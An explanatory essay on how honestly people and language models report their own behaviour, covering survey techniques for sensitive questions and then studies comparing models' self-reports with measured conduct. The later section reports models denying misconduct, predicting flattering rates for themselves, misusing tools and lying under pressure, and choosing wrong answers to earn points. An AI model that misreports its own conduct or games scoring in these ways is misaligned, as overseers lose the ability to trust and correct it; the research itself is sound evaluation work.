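The biologist Robert Trivers proposed in the 1970s that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. A person who knows she is lying may look nervous or struggle to keep her story consistent while suppressing the truth, and believing the story removes both problems. William von Hippel and Trivers developed the theory in 2011, adding that people usually punish a sincere mistake less than a lie. In their account, people can deceive themselves by stopping their search for evidence once they like the answer, or by interpreting and remembering evidence selectively, without having to hide a known truth from themselves.

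*Deception and self-deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2019) tested whether having a reason to persuade others makes people more overconfident, using two experiments with 688 participants in total. After a difficult task, half of the participants learned that they could earn money by convincing others in person that they had done well. When the researchers privately asked how well they thought they had done, this group was more overconfident than the rest. The researchers also raised some participants' confidence with imperfect feedback, which made them more persuasive. The experiments are good evidence that a reason to persuade others can change what people believe about themselves, but they measured beliefs about ability rather than honesty, and they can't show why the tendency evolved.

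Critics doubt that evolution would have favoured self-deception as a defence against being caught lying, since it does harm and people are poor at catching liars. In experiments, people distinguish lies from truths only about 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Von Hippel and Trivers reply that these experiments usually involve strangers, low stakes and no chance to ask questions, so they underestimate how well people catch liars in ordinary life. Steven Pinker objected separately that an inflated belief is merely an error unless the person also holds the accurate one somewhere in her mind. This matters for auditing because a better question might bring out a truth that someone registered and then put aside, but it cannot help if she never registered it.

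### Frequent liars who admit it

Some people seem not to need any of these defences. Halevy, Shalvi and Verschuere (2014), in *Being Honest About Dishonesty*, asked 527 people how often they had lied in the past 24 hours. About 41% said they hadn't lied, while 5% of participants accounted for 40% of the reported lies. Some also did a die-roll test, and those who had admitted to more lying tended to report higher rolls, so the self-reports had some validity. Frequent lying also correlated with psychopathic traits, and Verschuere suggests that such people may have little trouble admitting that they lie.

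The die-roll test had little lying to detect. Verschuere and colleagues report an average roll of 3.63, compared with an honest average of 3.50 and a maximum of 6, so participants gained only about 5% of what they could have by lying. The correlation may also depend on a few people, and it doesn't show that everyone who lies often will admit it, especially to an employer.

A denial is less reliable when the conduct is common. Suppose 5 of 100 workers often falsify their logs and 3 of them admit it when asked in confidence. Then only 2 of the 97 who deny it are lying. If 60 of the 100 sometimes skip a step and only 10 admit it, 50 of the 90 denials are false. In both cases an admission is probably true, since a worker has little reason to invent one.

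## How the way a question is asked changes the answer

A worker who remembers skipping a step may still choose not to admit it. Social desirability, the pull towards answers that make the respondent look good to others, produces the deliberate shading in the error model. It is why the worker who believed she followed the procedure 91% of the time wrote 100% on a form her supervisor would read. Survey researchers have developed many ways of asking the question that might bring her answer down to 91%.

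According to *Pouring water into wine*, the usual advice is to word questions neutrally, promise anonymity and train interviewers not to show judgement. Removing the interviewer also helps somewhat. *More is not always better* (Höglinger and Jann, 2018) describes a study in which Kreuter and colleagues asked university alumni about their own poor grades by telephone interview, automated voice system or online survey, and checked the answers against the university's records. False denials were most common with an interviewer, but they remained common without one.

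### Scales that look for answers too good to be true

A researcher can try to measure how much each respondent flatters herself instead of changing the question. Early social desirability scales listed admirable but rare habits, such as never being irritated, and treated anyone who claimed many of them as unreliable. The psychologist Delroy Paulhus argued in the 1980s that these scales mixed up self-deceptive enhancement, a favourable view of oneself that the person sincerely holds, with impression management, the deliberate shading of answers for an audience.

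Paulhus's questionnaire, the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding, has 20 statements each for self-deceptive enhancement and impression management. Someone high in self-deceptive enhancement might claim never to regret a decision, which is a matter of opinion, while someone high in impression management might claim never to have dropped litter, and should know whether that is true. The usual scoring counts only the most extreme answers, because a person can reasonably claim to be fairly decisive or fairly tidy. Paulhus found that impression management scores rose more than self-deception scores when people answered in public instead of anonymously, as expected if only impression management depends on an audience.

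Some people who score high on the impression management scale are telling the truth, for example when they say they never drop litter. Ingo Zettler and colleagues tested this in 2015 with a game in which participants could cheat for money, and high scorers cheated less than low scorers. A high score in an anonymous survey may therefore be a sign of good conduct, and an auditor who marked down high scorers' self-reports would penalise some of the most honest people. In a job interview, where everybody has a reason to exaggerate their virtues, the same score could mean something else. Robert McCrae and Paul Costa found in 1983 that correcting people's descriptions of their own personalities for social desirability generally did not bring those descriptions closer to the ones their spouses gave.

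### Randomised response

The statistician Stanley Warner suggested in 1965 that people would answer more truthfully if their answers didn't give them away. In his *Randomized Response*, chance decides which question each person answers, and the interviewer never learns which one.

Suppose an auditor gives each worker a spinner. With probability p it points to the statement "I skipped the power step this month", and otherwise to "I did not skip the power step this month". The worker spins in private and says only "yes" or "no". A yes can come from someone who skipped the step and got the first statement, or from someone who didn't and got the second:

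observed yes = p × true rate + (1 − p) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed yes = (2p − 1) × true rate + 1 − p

and therefore

true rate = (observed yes + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

If p is 0.75 and 35% of workers say yes, the true rate is (0.35 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.5, or 20%. A group of 100 workers, 20 of whom skipped the step, would produce that 35%. Of the 20 who skipped it, 15 get the first statement and say yes. Of the 80 who didn't, 20 get the second statement and say yes.

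Only 15 of those 35 workers skipped the step, so a yes doesn't show that a worker skipped it. This protection makes the auditor's estimate less precise. In a sample of 1,000 workers with a true rate of 20%, the standard error would be about 1.3 percentage points if everyone answered a direct question honestly, and about 3.0 points with the spinner. She would need nearly six times as many workers to get the same precision with the spinner. Moving p closer to 0.5 protects the workers better but makes the estimate even noisier, and at exactly 0.5 the answers contain no information about the true rate.

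Blume, Lai and Lim found some support for Warner's reasoning in *Eliciting Private Information with Noise*. They turned his method into a laboratory game, and people answered truthfully significantly more often with randomisation than without it. But the method also asks innocent people to say something that sounds like an admission. A worker who always cuts the power and gets the second statement has to answer yes to an auditor who is investigating skipped steps. If she says no to be safe, she lowers the estimate, and if enough workers do this, the estimate falls below zero. With p at 0.75, a workforce that never skipped the step should still give 25% yes answers. If only 20% say yes, the formula gives an estimated rate of −10%.

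In nine experiments, John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2018, *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth*) found that randomised response could produce estimates that were lower and less accurate than those from direct questions, and sometimes negative. The problem disappeared when the behaviour was socially desirable, or when the researchers merely described it that way. This fits their explanation that people feared their innocent answers would look like admissions. Changing the procedure to ease this fear reduced the problem.

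### List experiments and the crosswise model

A list experiment asks people for a count instead of a direct answer. The researcher randomly divides respondents into two groups. The first group sees a few harmless statements, such as "I cycle to work", and reports how many are true without saying which. The second group sees the same list with the sensitive statement added. If the first group averages 1.9 and the second averages 2.1, the difference of 0.2 implies that the sensitive statement is true of 20% of people. Researchers have since run a list experiment on language models.

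A respondent loses her privacy if every statement on the long list applies to her, because her count then reveals that the sensitive one does. A good list therefore includes statements that are rarely true together. Estimates are less precise here too, because the researcher has to detect a small difference between two averages that vary for unrelated reasons.

Bryn Rosenfeld, Kosuke Imai and Jacob Shapiro compared survey estimates with the official result of a 2011 referendum on abortion in Mississippi. People asked directly underreported voting against the measure. A list experiment came much closer to the official count, and randomised response came closer still. That is encouraging, but individual errors can cancel out and still leave a correct total.

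The crosswise model, a newer variant of randomised response, needs no spinner. Respondents read a sensitive question together with a harmless one, such as whether their mother's birthday is in January or February, and say only whether their two answers are the same or different. Neither reply is obviously safer, so an innocent person has less reason to break the rules. Warner's formula still applies, but the share who reply "the same" replaces the observed share of yes answers, and the chance of such a birthday, about one in six, replaces p.

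For years, researchers considered this method an improvement because it produced higher estimates than direct questions for behaviour such as plagiarism and tax evasion. They assumed that people hide misconduct but never falsely admit it. *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research* (Höglinger and Diekmann, 2017) tested that assumption by asking about things that almost nobody had experienced. The survey of 1,685 members of a German online panel included questions on whether people had ever received a donated organ or had Chagas disease, a tropical infection that is very rare in Germany. When asked directly, none of 548 people reported a donated organ and two of 547 reported the disease. The crosswise estimates were 8% and 5%.

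Careless answers could produce errors of this size. If nobody has had the disease, about 83% of respondents should answer no to both questions and so reply "the same". Suppose one in ten respondents instead picks a reply at random. The share replying "the same" falls to 80%, and the formula turns this into a disease rate of 5%. Random answers pull the estimate towards 50%, so they inflate it most when the behaviour is rare, as most serious misconduct is. But Höglinger and Diekmann found no single cause of the error. Hurrying through the instructions, some poorly chosen birthday questions and the lack of a "don't know" option each seemed to explain only part of it.

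*More than random responding* (Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch, 2022) defends the crosswise model, arguing that its higher estimates are not just a product of random answers. In an earlier study of 1,946 students, *Nothing but the truth?* (Hoffmann, Meisters and Musch, 2021), some participants were told to make themselves look good. The instruction badly distorted the answers to a direct question about a traffic offence but left the crosswise estimates unchanged. This shows that the method is hard to fake, but its results can still be wrong for other reasons. *False Positives and the “More-Is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research* (Wolter and Diekmann) compared the crosswise model with list experiments and found that the crosswise model suffered more from false positives.

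An auditor who uses any of these methods can easily copy Höglinger and Diekmann's check by adding a question about a machine the site has never owned. If the method estimates that 6% of the workforce has operated it without a guard, she knows not to trust a 6% rate on the other questions.

### Asking people who are known to have cheated

The strongest test compares each answer with what that person did. Höglinger and Jann recruited 6,505 people through Mechanical Turk and gave each a chance to win $2 dishonestly. In one game, participants privately predicted a die roll, rolled the die on screen and reported whether they had been right. Nobody could check the predictions, so the researchers estimated the number of cheaters from how far claimed wins exceeded the number expected by chance. In the other game, participants reported whether they had rolled a six, and the computer recorded the roll.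 The researchers later asked participants whether they had reported honestly, using either a direct question or one of three indirect methods.

About 25% of participants cheated in the prediction game. When asked directly, only 10% of the cheaters admitted it. Two versions of randomised response did little or no better. In one, respondents answered a harmless question instead if an acquaintance's house number began with a high digit. In the other, some people received hidden instructions to tick "yes" or "no" regardless of the truth. With the crosswise model, almost 30% of cheaters admitted it, but 10.7% of honest players were also counted as cheaters.

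Its overall estimate of a little over 15% was the closest to the truth, which made it look like the best method. Because honest players outnumbered cheaters three to one, however, about half of that estimate came from people who had done nothing wrong:

0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 10.7% = 7.5% + 8.0% = 15.5%

In the other game, where about 5% cheated, the crosswise model overestimated cheating by about 8 percentage points, while the direct question gave a roughly correct estimate. None of the indirect methods classified people more accurately overall than asking them directly.

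Auditors may learn more from comparing the two games than from comparing the methods. When asked directly, about 70% of cheaters admitted cheating if the computer could have recorded the roll, compared with 10% if nobody could check. Part of this difference must come from who cheated, since people who lie about a roll that others can see are probably unusual, and some may have misunderstood the rules. But a gap of 60 points suggests that the prospect of a check increases candour far more than any spinner does.

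### The bogus pipeline

In 1971 the psychologists Edward Jones and Harold Sigall proposed encouraging honest answers by making people think their answers can be checked, even when they can't. They called the method the bogus pipeline, because participants believe that the researcher has a direct line to their real opinions. The researcher attaches electrodes to a participant and explains that the machine detects what people truly think. To convince her, he has it "read" a few opinions that he secretly copied from a form she filled out earlier. She then has to predict what the machine will show for the sensitive questions, and if she thinks it will expose a lie, she has little reason to lie.

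Neal Roese and David Jamieson reviewed two decades of these studies in 1993 and found that the procedure moderately increased answers that people would normally avoid. Most of the studies had no criterion, so they share the weakness of the early crosswise research. A 1978 experiment by Barbara Quigley-Fernandez and James Tedeschi is an exception. Another student, who was working for the researchers, gave participants information they weren't supposed to have about a test, so the researchers knew who had something to confess. Participants attached to the machine were more likely to confess than those who weren't.

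The bogus pipeline requires deceiving people to get honest answers, and it works only on those who haven't heard of it. An auditor can often get the same benefit without deception by telling the worker before the interview that she will compare some of the answers with the machine's power log, and then doing so.

### The Bayesian truth serum

An organisation can also reward candour. Regulators try to do this by being lenient with firms that report themselves, but they need a way to check the reports. In 2004 Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a method for rewarding honest answers that nobody can check.

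Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. Her score has two parts:

information score = log (actual share giving her answer / share that people predicted for it)

prediction score = sum over all answers of: actual share × log (her predicted share / actual share)

The first part rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted, using the geometric mean of the predictions in Prelec's method. The second part is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. Suppose an auditor asks inspectors whether they have ever passed a machine without opening it. People typically predict that 20% will say yes, and 30% do. Everyone who said yes gets log (0.30 / 0.20), or about 0.41 with natural logarithms, and everyone who said no gets log (0.70 / 0.80), or about −0.13. A person who predicted 20% loses another 0.03, and a person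 who predicted 30% loses nothing.

Although "yes" won in the example whether or not it was true, this should reward the truth because people use themselves as evidence about others, as in the social projection that Tappin and McKay studied. An inspector who has passed a machine unopened will tend to think the habit is more common than her colleagues think it is. She therefore expects yes answers to exceed the typical prediction, so she expects to do better by saying yes. An inspector who has never done it expects fewer yes answers than the typical prediction, and so expects to do better by saying no. The argument requires that there are many respondents, that they start from the same beliefs and differ only in their own experience, and that most of the others are answering truthfully.

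Ray Weaver and Prelec tested the truth serum in 2013 with questionnaires that asked people which brands, terms and other items they recognised. A third of the items were invented, so any claim to recognise one of those was false. People whose payment depended on their truth-serum scores claimed to recognise fewer invented items than control groups did, even when the researchers also gave them a reason to exaggerate.

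### Asking psychologists about their own research

The best-known use of the serum is a survey that Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec published in 2012. They emailed 5,964 psychologists at major US universities and asked whether they had ever engaged in each of ten questionable research practices, most of which make a chance result look like a real one. The survey was anonymous, and 2,155 responded. The researchers told some of them that the truthfulness of their answers, as scored by the serum, would determine how much money went to a charity they chose. They told the others only that a donation would be made.

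| Practice admitted | Ordinary survey | With the truth serum |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting everything the study measured | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Reporting only the studies that "worked" | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Stopping data collection early because the desired result had appeared | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

The serum increased admissions most for the practices that people found hardest to defend, as we would expect if they had been hiding those most. After allowing for ten comparisons, only the increases for early stopping and for unexpected findings are statistically clear. The figures for falsification come from a handful of people. Respondents were given a link to the article about the scoring formula but never saw the formula itself, so we can't tell from the survey whether it matters, and a request for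 honesty with a charity donation at stake might have worked as well.

The researchers suspected that even these rates were too low, so they asked what share of other psychologists had engaged in each practice and what share of those would admit it. If 20% admit to a practice and only half of those who did it would admit it, the true rate is 40%. Combining these estimates raised the figure for falsifying data to 9%. That figure made headlines, but it depends heavily on guesses about what colleagues had done and would admit.

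In *Questionable Research Practices Revisited*, Fiedler and Schwarz (2015) show that such guesses may be unreliable. They asked 35 graduate students in the Netherlands what percentage of all hypothesis tests involved each practice. The answers should have been much lower than the share of researchers who had ever used the practice, but they nearly matched the admission rates in the American survey. The students seem to have judged how plausible each practice sounded instead of answering the question asked.

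They also criticise the wording of the American survey. A careful researcher who runs dozens of minor checks can't publish them all, so she has to say yes when a survey asks whether she has failed to report all of a study's measures. The survey counted her with people who buried an inconvenient result. But their most serious objection is to treating the share of people who have ever done something as its prevalence, since nearly everyone has told a lie, but most statements aren't lies. They propose multiplying two numbers:

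prevalence = share of researchers who have ever done it × how often they do it

A revised survey of 1,138 members of the German Psychological Society asked about ten questionable research practices, seven of them in new wording. Anyone who admitted a practice also estimated how often it had affected their published findings. While 47% admitted presenting an unexpected finding as predicted, the practice had affected only an estimated 10% of findings. For rounding down a p value (a measure of how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect), the figures were 22% and 3.9%. Across the ten practices, the share of respondents who admitted ever using a practice was about five times the share of findings it had affected.

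The distinction is sound, and an auditor should copy it, because "Have you ever skipped the power step?" and "On how many of your last 20 jobs did you skip it?" measure different things. The lower German figures are less certain, since people who shade their answers can also understate how often they did something. The new wording could also discourage admissions. The original question asked about collecting more data after looking at the results, while the revision asked about doing so in order to make them significant. The revision rules out innocent reasons for collecting more data, but it also asks respondents to confess to a motive. The two surveys agreed more on how the ten practices ranked than on how high the admission rates were, with a correlation of .84 between the two sets of rates.

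The answer options also affect how much people admit. In a smaller survey by the American team, 133 people at a research conference answered questions about 25 practices. Those who could only tick yes or no admitted to an average of 3.8 practices, compared with 6.0 for those who could choose between "never", "once or twice", "occasionally" and "frequently". People who have done something once apparently don't feel that "yes" describes them. Auditors can easily add a "once or twice" option.

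### Signatures and oaths

Many forms end with a signed statement that the answers are true. In 2012, Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar and three colleagues, including Ariely and Gino, claimed that people answer more honestly if they sign at the top, before answering. Their evidence included two laboratory experiments and a field study at a car insurer. Customers who signed first reported driving about 10% more than those who signed at the end, although higher mileage could raise their premiums. Some government agencies changed their forms.

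In 2020, the original team and two other researchers reported that they couldn't reproduce the effect. Five new experiments with 4,559 participants found no benefit from signing first. A closer repetition of one of the original experiments, this time with 1,235 participants, also found none. In 2021, Data Colada examined the insurance data and found signs of fabrication. Real mileages cluster around typical values, but these were spread evenly from zero to 50,000 miles, with none higher. The journal retracted the paper that year.

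These studies compared signing first with signing last, so they don't show whether a promise of honesty is better than none. IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025) gives the Dutch bankers' oath as an example of such a promise and describes earlier results on oaths as mixed. A team led by Janis Zickfeld then ran a much larger trial, published as *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*. Forty-four researchers proposed and selected 21 oaths, and 21,506 people in the UK and the US played a game in which they could keep more money by evading tax. Some took one of the oaths before playing, and others took none.

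Ten of the 21 oaths significantly improved tax compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. About one would look significant by chance alone, so ten is good evidence that some of them work. But the other 11 had no clear effect, and neither experts nor laypeople could predict which oaths would work best, so a company that writes its own can't assume it has picked a good one. The participants also swore before they had done anything wrong, and only a small sum in an online game was at stake. A worker who signs a statement about last month's inspections may already have something to hide, and she could lose her job by telling the truth.

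### Candour without knowledge

All of these methods can help when a person knows the truth and hides it, but they can't correct what she believes. A worker who overestimates her own compliance can use the spinner correctly, swear an oath and sit attached to Jones and Sigall's machine, and her honest answer will still be too high. The truth serum rewards people for reporting what they believe, so if most inspectors sincerely think they open every machine, it will reward them for saying so. The shoppers who denied that position had affected their choice of stockings would presumably have denied it under the serum too.

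The survey of psychologists may show respondents excusing themselves. Those who admitted to a practice rated how defensible their own use of it was, from 0 (not defensible) to 2 (defensible), and the average was 1.70. In a follow-up, respondents rated the same practices in general, whether or not they had engaged in them, and the averages for different fields ran from about 0.5 to 0.7. Part of the gap may arise because people who find a practice acceptable are more likely to adopt it. But to the extent that respondents were excusing themselves, a promise to donate to charity wouldn't have changed their answers, because they believed the excuse.

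To learn whether workers are hiding lapses or are unaware of them, an auditor can randomly assign some to answer under their names and others anonymously. If the anonymous group admits to twice as many lapses, the named group was probably hiding something. If the two groups give the same answers, the workers may be candid and right, candid but mistaken, or unconvinced that the survey is anonymous. She can find out which only by checking their answers against an independent record, such as the power log.

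## What language models say about their own behaviour

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers first train it on a huge collection of text, then train it further to give the kinds of answers they want. If an auditor asks a model whether it would mislead a customer, the model may answer "I would never do that" even if it would, because AI assistants in its training text talk that way or because its developers rewarded such answers.

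A model's description of itself could still carry information. Training that makes a model cautious might also make it describe itself as cautious, and a model might be able to predict its response to a request, since the same network produces both. But training can also change the description without changing the behaviour. Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, had 22 models rate themselves on 464 pairs of opposite traits, such as cruel and kind. The closest fictional matches for the commercial models included Data, the android in *Star Trek*. They point out that models that describe themselves as precise also make up facts, and they treat the self-ratings as products of training, not as neutral measurements of character.

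Nobody knows whether a language model has anything like the private belief behind a worker's self-report, so the terms of the error model are hard to separate here. But validity is easier to measure in language models than in people, because researchers can put a model in the same situation many times, and nothing carries over from one conversation to the next unless they supply the record.

### Comparing predictions with measured behaviour

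Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, used nine evaluations, or standardised tests of behaviour, to check whether models can predict what they will do. The evaluations covered:

- demographic bias
- exam knowledge
- giving in to a user who is wrong
- choosing a wrong answer to earn more points
- misusing tools under pressure
- lying under pressure
- breaking an airline's booking policy
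- handing customers over to a human
- harmful acts such as blackmail

The study tested six small and mid-sized models and three of the most capable models then available (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). Each of these three ran with and without step-by-step reasoning, making twelve entries in all.

Blandfort and Pawar measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. They asked it 20 multiple-choice questions in each of 57 exam subjects, and whenever it answered correctly, the user then insisted that a different option was right. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would abandon 0% of its correct answers in every subject, but it abandoned some, and more in some subjects than in others. In the subject that Blandfort and Pawar use as an illustration, it also predicted 0% for "a capable AI assistant", so it didn't rate itself above other assistants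 there.

The main results use the correlation between predicted and measured rates across situations, such as the exam subjects. A high correlation would mean that a model's predictions show where it is most likely to give in, even if the predicted rates themselves are wrong. A model that predicts the same rate everywhere scores zero.

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
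|---|---|
| Model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | .04 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, given the same description | .16 |
| Its answer about itself, given its own past results | .19 |
| A different model's answer about it, given the same results | .28 |
| Its answer about itself, given the exact test questions | .24 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, given the exact questions | .28 |
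| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact questions | .35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | .53 |

When models had only a description to go on, their predictions about themselves were almost unrelated to what they did. Seeing the exact test questions helped, but it helped just as much when the models had to predict what "capable AI agents in general" would do. (The gap between .24 and .28 is small enough to be chance.) Nisbett and Wilson found something similar in people, whose explanations of their own judgements were no better than an outsider's guess. The models seem to predict their own behaviour from a rough theory of how AI assistants behave.

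Two rows of the table exaggerate how well outsiders do. The figure of .35 comes from averaging several models' answers, which removes noise found in a single answer. Claude Sonnet 4, the model that read other models' past results, may have been a better forecaster than some of them. Blandfort and Pawar therefore made fairer comparisons as well. One model's predictions from the exact questions correlated at .27 with its own behaviour and at .25 with another model's. Models also predicted no better from their own past results than from another model's.

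Models may still have a little self-knowledge, because their predictions based on the exact questions added something to what other models' behaviour already revealed (a partial correlation of .12), mostly on demographic bias and giving in. But a model could also achieve this by reading the questions more carefully than the other models did. In preliminary data, models seemed to know more about themselves than about others on tool misuse and exam knowledge. That advantage disappeared in the final data, which Blandfort and Pawar did not use until they had written down their predictions. Of their 13 predictions, nine held, one held in part and three failed.

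These results mean little if models all behave alike, because then there is nothing individual to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of each behaviour was particular to a model:

model-specific share = 1 − (correlation with other models' behaviour / highest correlation that noise allows)²

If a model's behaviour correlates at .60 with that of other models, and noise would limit even a perfect prediction to .90, the share specific to that model is 1 − (.60/.90)², or 56%. The estimates ran from about 4% for exam knowledge to about 97% for breaking the airline's policy. Models therefore had the most to know about themselves on the airline task, but self-knowledge was hard to show there because the task had only seven situations to compare, and the models saw only the start of each long exchange before predicting how it would end.

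The most capable models were not detectably better at describing themselves. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, their self-reports were better than the smaller models' by .02 (95% confidence interval −.12 to .17), so a modest advantage is still possible.

### Denials and flattery

In every situation, every model denied that it would misuse tools under pressure. This was accurate for GPT-5.5 and for Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning switched on, which never misused tools in the final tests. Most of the other models did. Because all the models gave the same answer, an auditor couldn't use the denials to tell them apart. Blandfort and Pawar left the models that never misbehaved out of the correlations, since there was no variation to predict, so their averages don't show how often a flat denial is correct.

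Models also gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehaviour, models given a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When models were given the exact questions, the gap was 9 points. On exam knowledge, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves. This resembles the better-than-average effect in people. Compared with the models' actual behaviour, the self-reports based on a description were 19 points too low on average across all nine evaluations. Blandfort and Pawar added the comparison with AI agents in general after seeing the final data, so it needs confirmation.

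An auditor who always asked about AI agents in general would reduce the average bias from 19 points to 7, but the typical error, ignoring its direction, would be about the same (27 points, compared with 25 for the self-reports). The average bias falls because the general question produces errors in both directions, which partly cancel out, while the self-reports tend to err in one direction. On choosing wrong answers for points, for example, the general question gave rates 31 points too high, while the self-reports were only 2 points too low on average.

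Blandfort and Pawar also tried methods that survey researchers use to encourage candour. A list experiment on six models took about half of all the calls they made to collect predictions, but its estimates had an average correlation of .00 with measured behaviour. Randomised response and slang each seemed to help on one evaluation, but only for one model. Asking models which of two situations was more likely to make them misbehave worked better (.22), perhaps because they didn't have to state an incriminating rate.

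The models denied misconduct more strongly when the question named it more clearly. One of Google's Gemini models predicted that it would choose wrong answers for points 75% of the time on average when the question only hinted at what that meant, but 0% of the time when the question spelled it out. For these models, precise wording mostly made clear which answer would look bad, whereas a precise definition of "follow the procedure" might make a worker's answer more accurate.

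Developers could try to train self-knowledge into a model. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour, and the models became better at the kind of prediction they were trained on, but not at other kinds. The training also changed how the models behaved, so their new self-descriptions partly described their behaviour before the training.

### A reliable questionnaire with little validity

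Earlier researchers had given language models personality tests written for people, so it was unclear whether the models lacked self-knowledge or the questions didn't suit them. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, in a new conversation each time.

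The answers grouped into five traits: responsiveness (adapting to the user), deference (sticking to the request and withholding judgement), guardedness (caution about doubtful requests), boldness (originality and strong opinions) and verbosity (preambles, disclaimers and extra offers). The questionnaire was excellent by the usual standards. Answers to items about the same trait agreed closely (Cronbach's alpha was at least .93), and scores barely changed when the models answered it again.

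Contreras gave each model 20 ordinary requests, five times each, to find out how it behaved. Three AI models acting as judges rated all 2,500 answers, and a group of 151 people rated 300 of them.

| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and AI judges | Human ratings and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
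| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 |

The average correlation between models' self-reports and human ratings was .09, with a 95% confidence interval from −.07 to .18. Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain this low correlation, since accurate self-reports could still have reached correlations between .55 and .78. Guardedness is the clearest failure, because people rated it more reliably than any other trait. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

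With only 25 models, the figures for single traits are imprecise. The correlation for verbosity could plausibly lie anywhere from −.18 to .70. If that correlation is real, it fits Vazire's account of self-knowledge in people, since verbosity is easy to see and attracts little praise or blame. Caution attracts more praise or blame, and Contreras suggests that training may lead models to describe themselves as careful regardless of how they behave. Even for verbosity, self-reports hardly predicted the number of words a model wrote (.12).

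The questionnaire's reliability also depended on keeping to one kind of question. Some items were statements to agree or disagree with, while others described a scenario and offered four possible actions. The two kinds ranked the models in unrelated orders (average correlation −.07), even when they concerned the same tendency. An auditor who used only the statements would get the same answer month after month and might take it as evidence of a stable trait.

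The self-reports of responsiveness agreed much better with AI judges' ratings than with people's ratings of the same models. The length and formatting of the answers did not explain the gap. The judges and the self-reports may reflect the same trained idea of a good assistant. The evidence for the gap is thin because it comes from a single test on one trait (p = .04), with no correction for the other traits. But if the gap is real, an auditor who checks a model's self-report by asking another model will sometimes get agreement that people's ratings wouldn't support.

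### Questions about one specific behaviour

Broad traits predict particular acts poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed .20. People's stated intentions about a specific act predict that act much better, with a correlation of about .47. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore asked 11 models about specific acts. For example, they asked whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game, rather than whether it was cautious in general, as in a standard personality test.

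The models then played the card game, which rewards some risk, and did three other tasks. One measured sycophancy by pressuring them to agree with a group, and another measured stereotypes in how they sorted words. The third, on honesty, tested how reliably they stated and updated their confidence in an answer, which is much narrower than testing whether they ever lie. Nobody told the models to act in line with their earlier answers. Some runs kept the questions and the task in the same conversation, and others started a new conversation for the task.

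| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in one setting and the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Card game | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Stereotypes | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

Within one conversation, models' self-reports about honesty, sycophancy and the card game had an average correlation of .40 with their behaviour, which is within the usual human range of about .25 to .50. The standard personality test predicted almost nothing under the same conditions. The wording of a question therefore matters a great deal, and a model's failure on a general questionnaire doesn't show that all its self-reports are worthless.

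The average leaves out stereotypes, where the relationship was reversed. The more strongly a model said it intended to sort without bias, the more stereotyped its sorting was. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this because people who try hard to suppress a bias can show the same reversal. They count it as support for their theory, since the self-reports do predict behaviour, but an auditor who took the answers at face value would draw the wrong conclusion.

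Separate conversations are closer to how an auditor would use self-reports, since customers seldom see a model's answers to a questionnaire. In separate conversations, the relationship between self-reports and behaviour mostly held for honesty but disappeared for sycophancy. The last column of the table suggests why. Models gave fairly similar self-reports in both settings, but how much they gave in to the group with the questionnaire in the conversation was unrelated to how much they gave in without it. The questionnaire seems to have influenced the sycophancy it was supposed to predict, much as asking people whether they will vote makes them more likely to do so.

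The averages also hide large differences between models. Only two of the 11, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, had self-reports that clearly predicted behaviour across separate conversations. For Qwen 235B, the correlation fell from .72 to −.14. Assigning the models characters to play made their self-reports more stable across conversations, but the other nine models' self-reports still did not clearly predict their behaviour. A company that gives its chatbot a careful persona may therefore make it describe itself as careful more consistently without changing how it behaves.

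These findings conflict with the negative ones less than they seem to, because each team calculated a different correlation. Contreras compared models with one another, to see whether the one that calls itself most cautious acts most cautiously. Blandfort and Pawar compared situations, to see whether a model can predict in which ones it is likely to misbehave. Kocielnik and colleagues compared runs of the same model under slightly different settings, such as reworded instructions. They found that when a model describes itself as more careful than usual, it sometimes acts more carefully too. Such a model could still be the most reckless of all, and nobody could tell from its self-reports.

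### Privileged access

A person with a toothache has privileged access to her pain, which an observer can only infer. A language model would have such access to its internal state if its answers about itself drew on that state and no outsider could match them by reading the same text.

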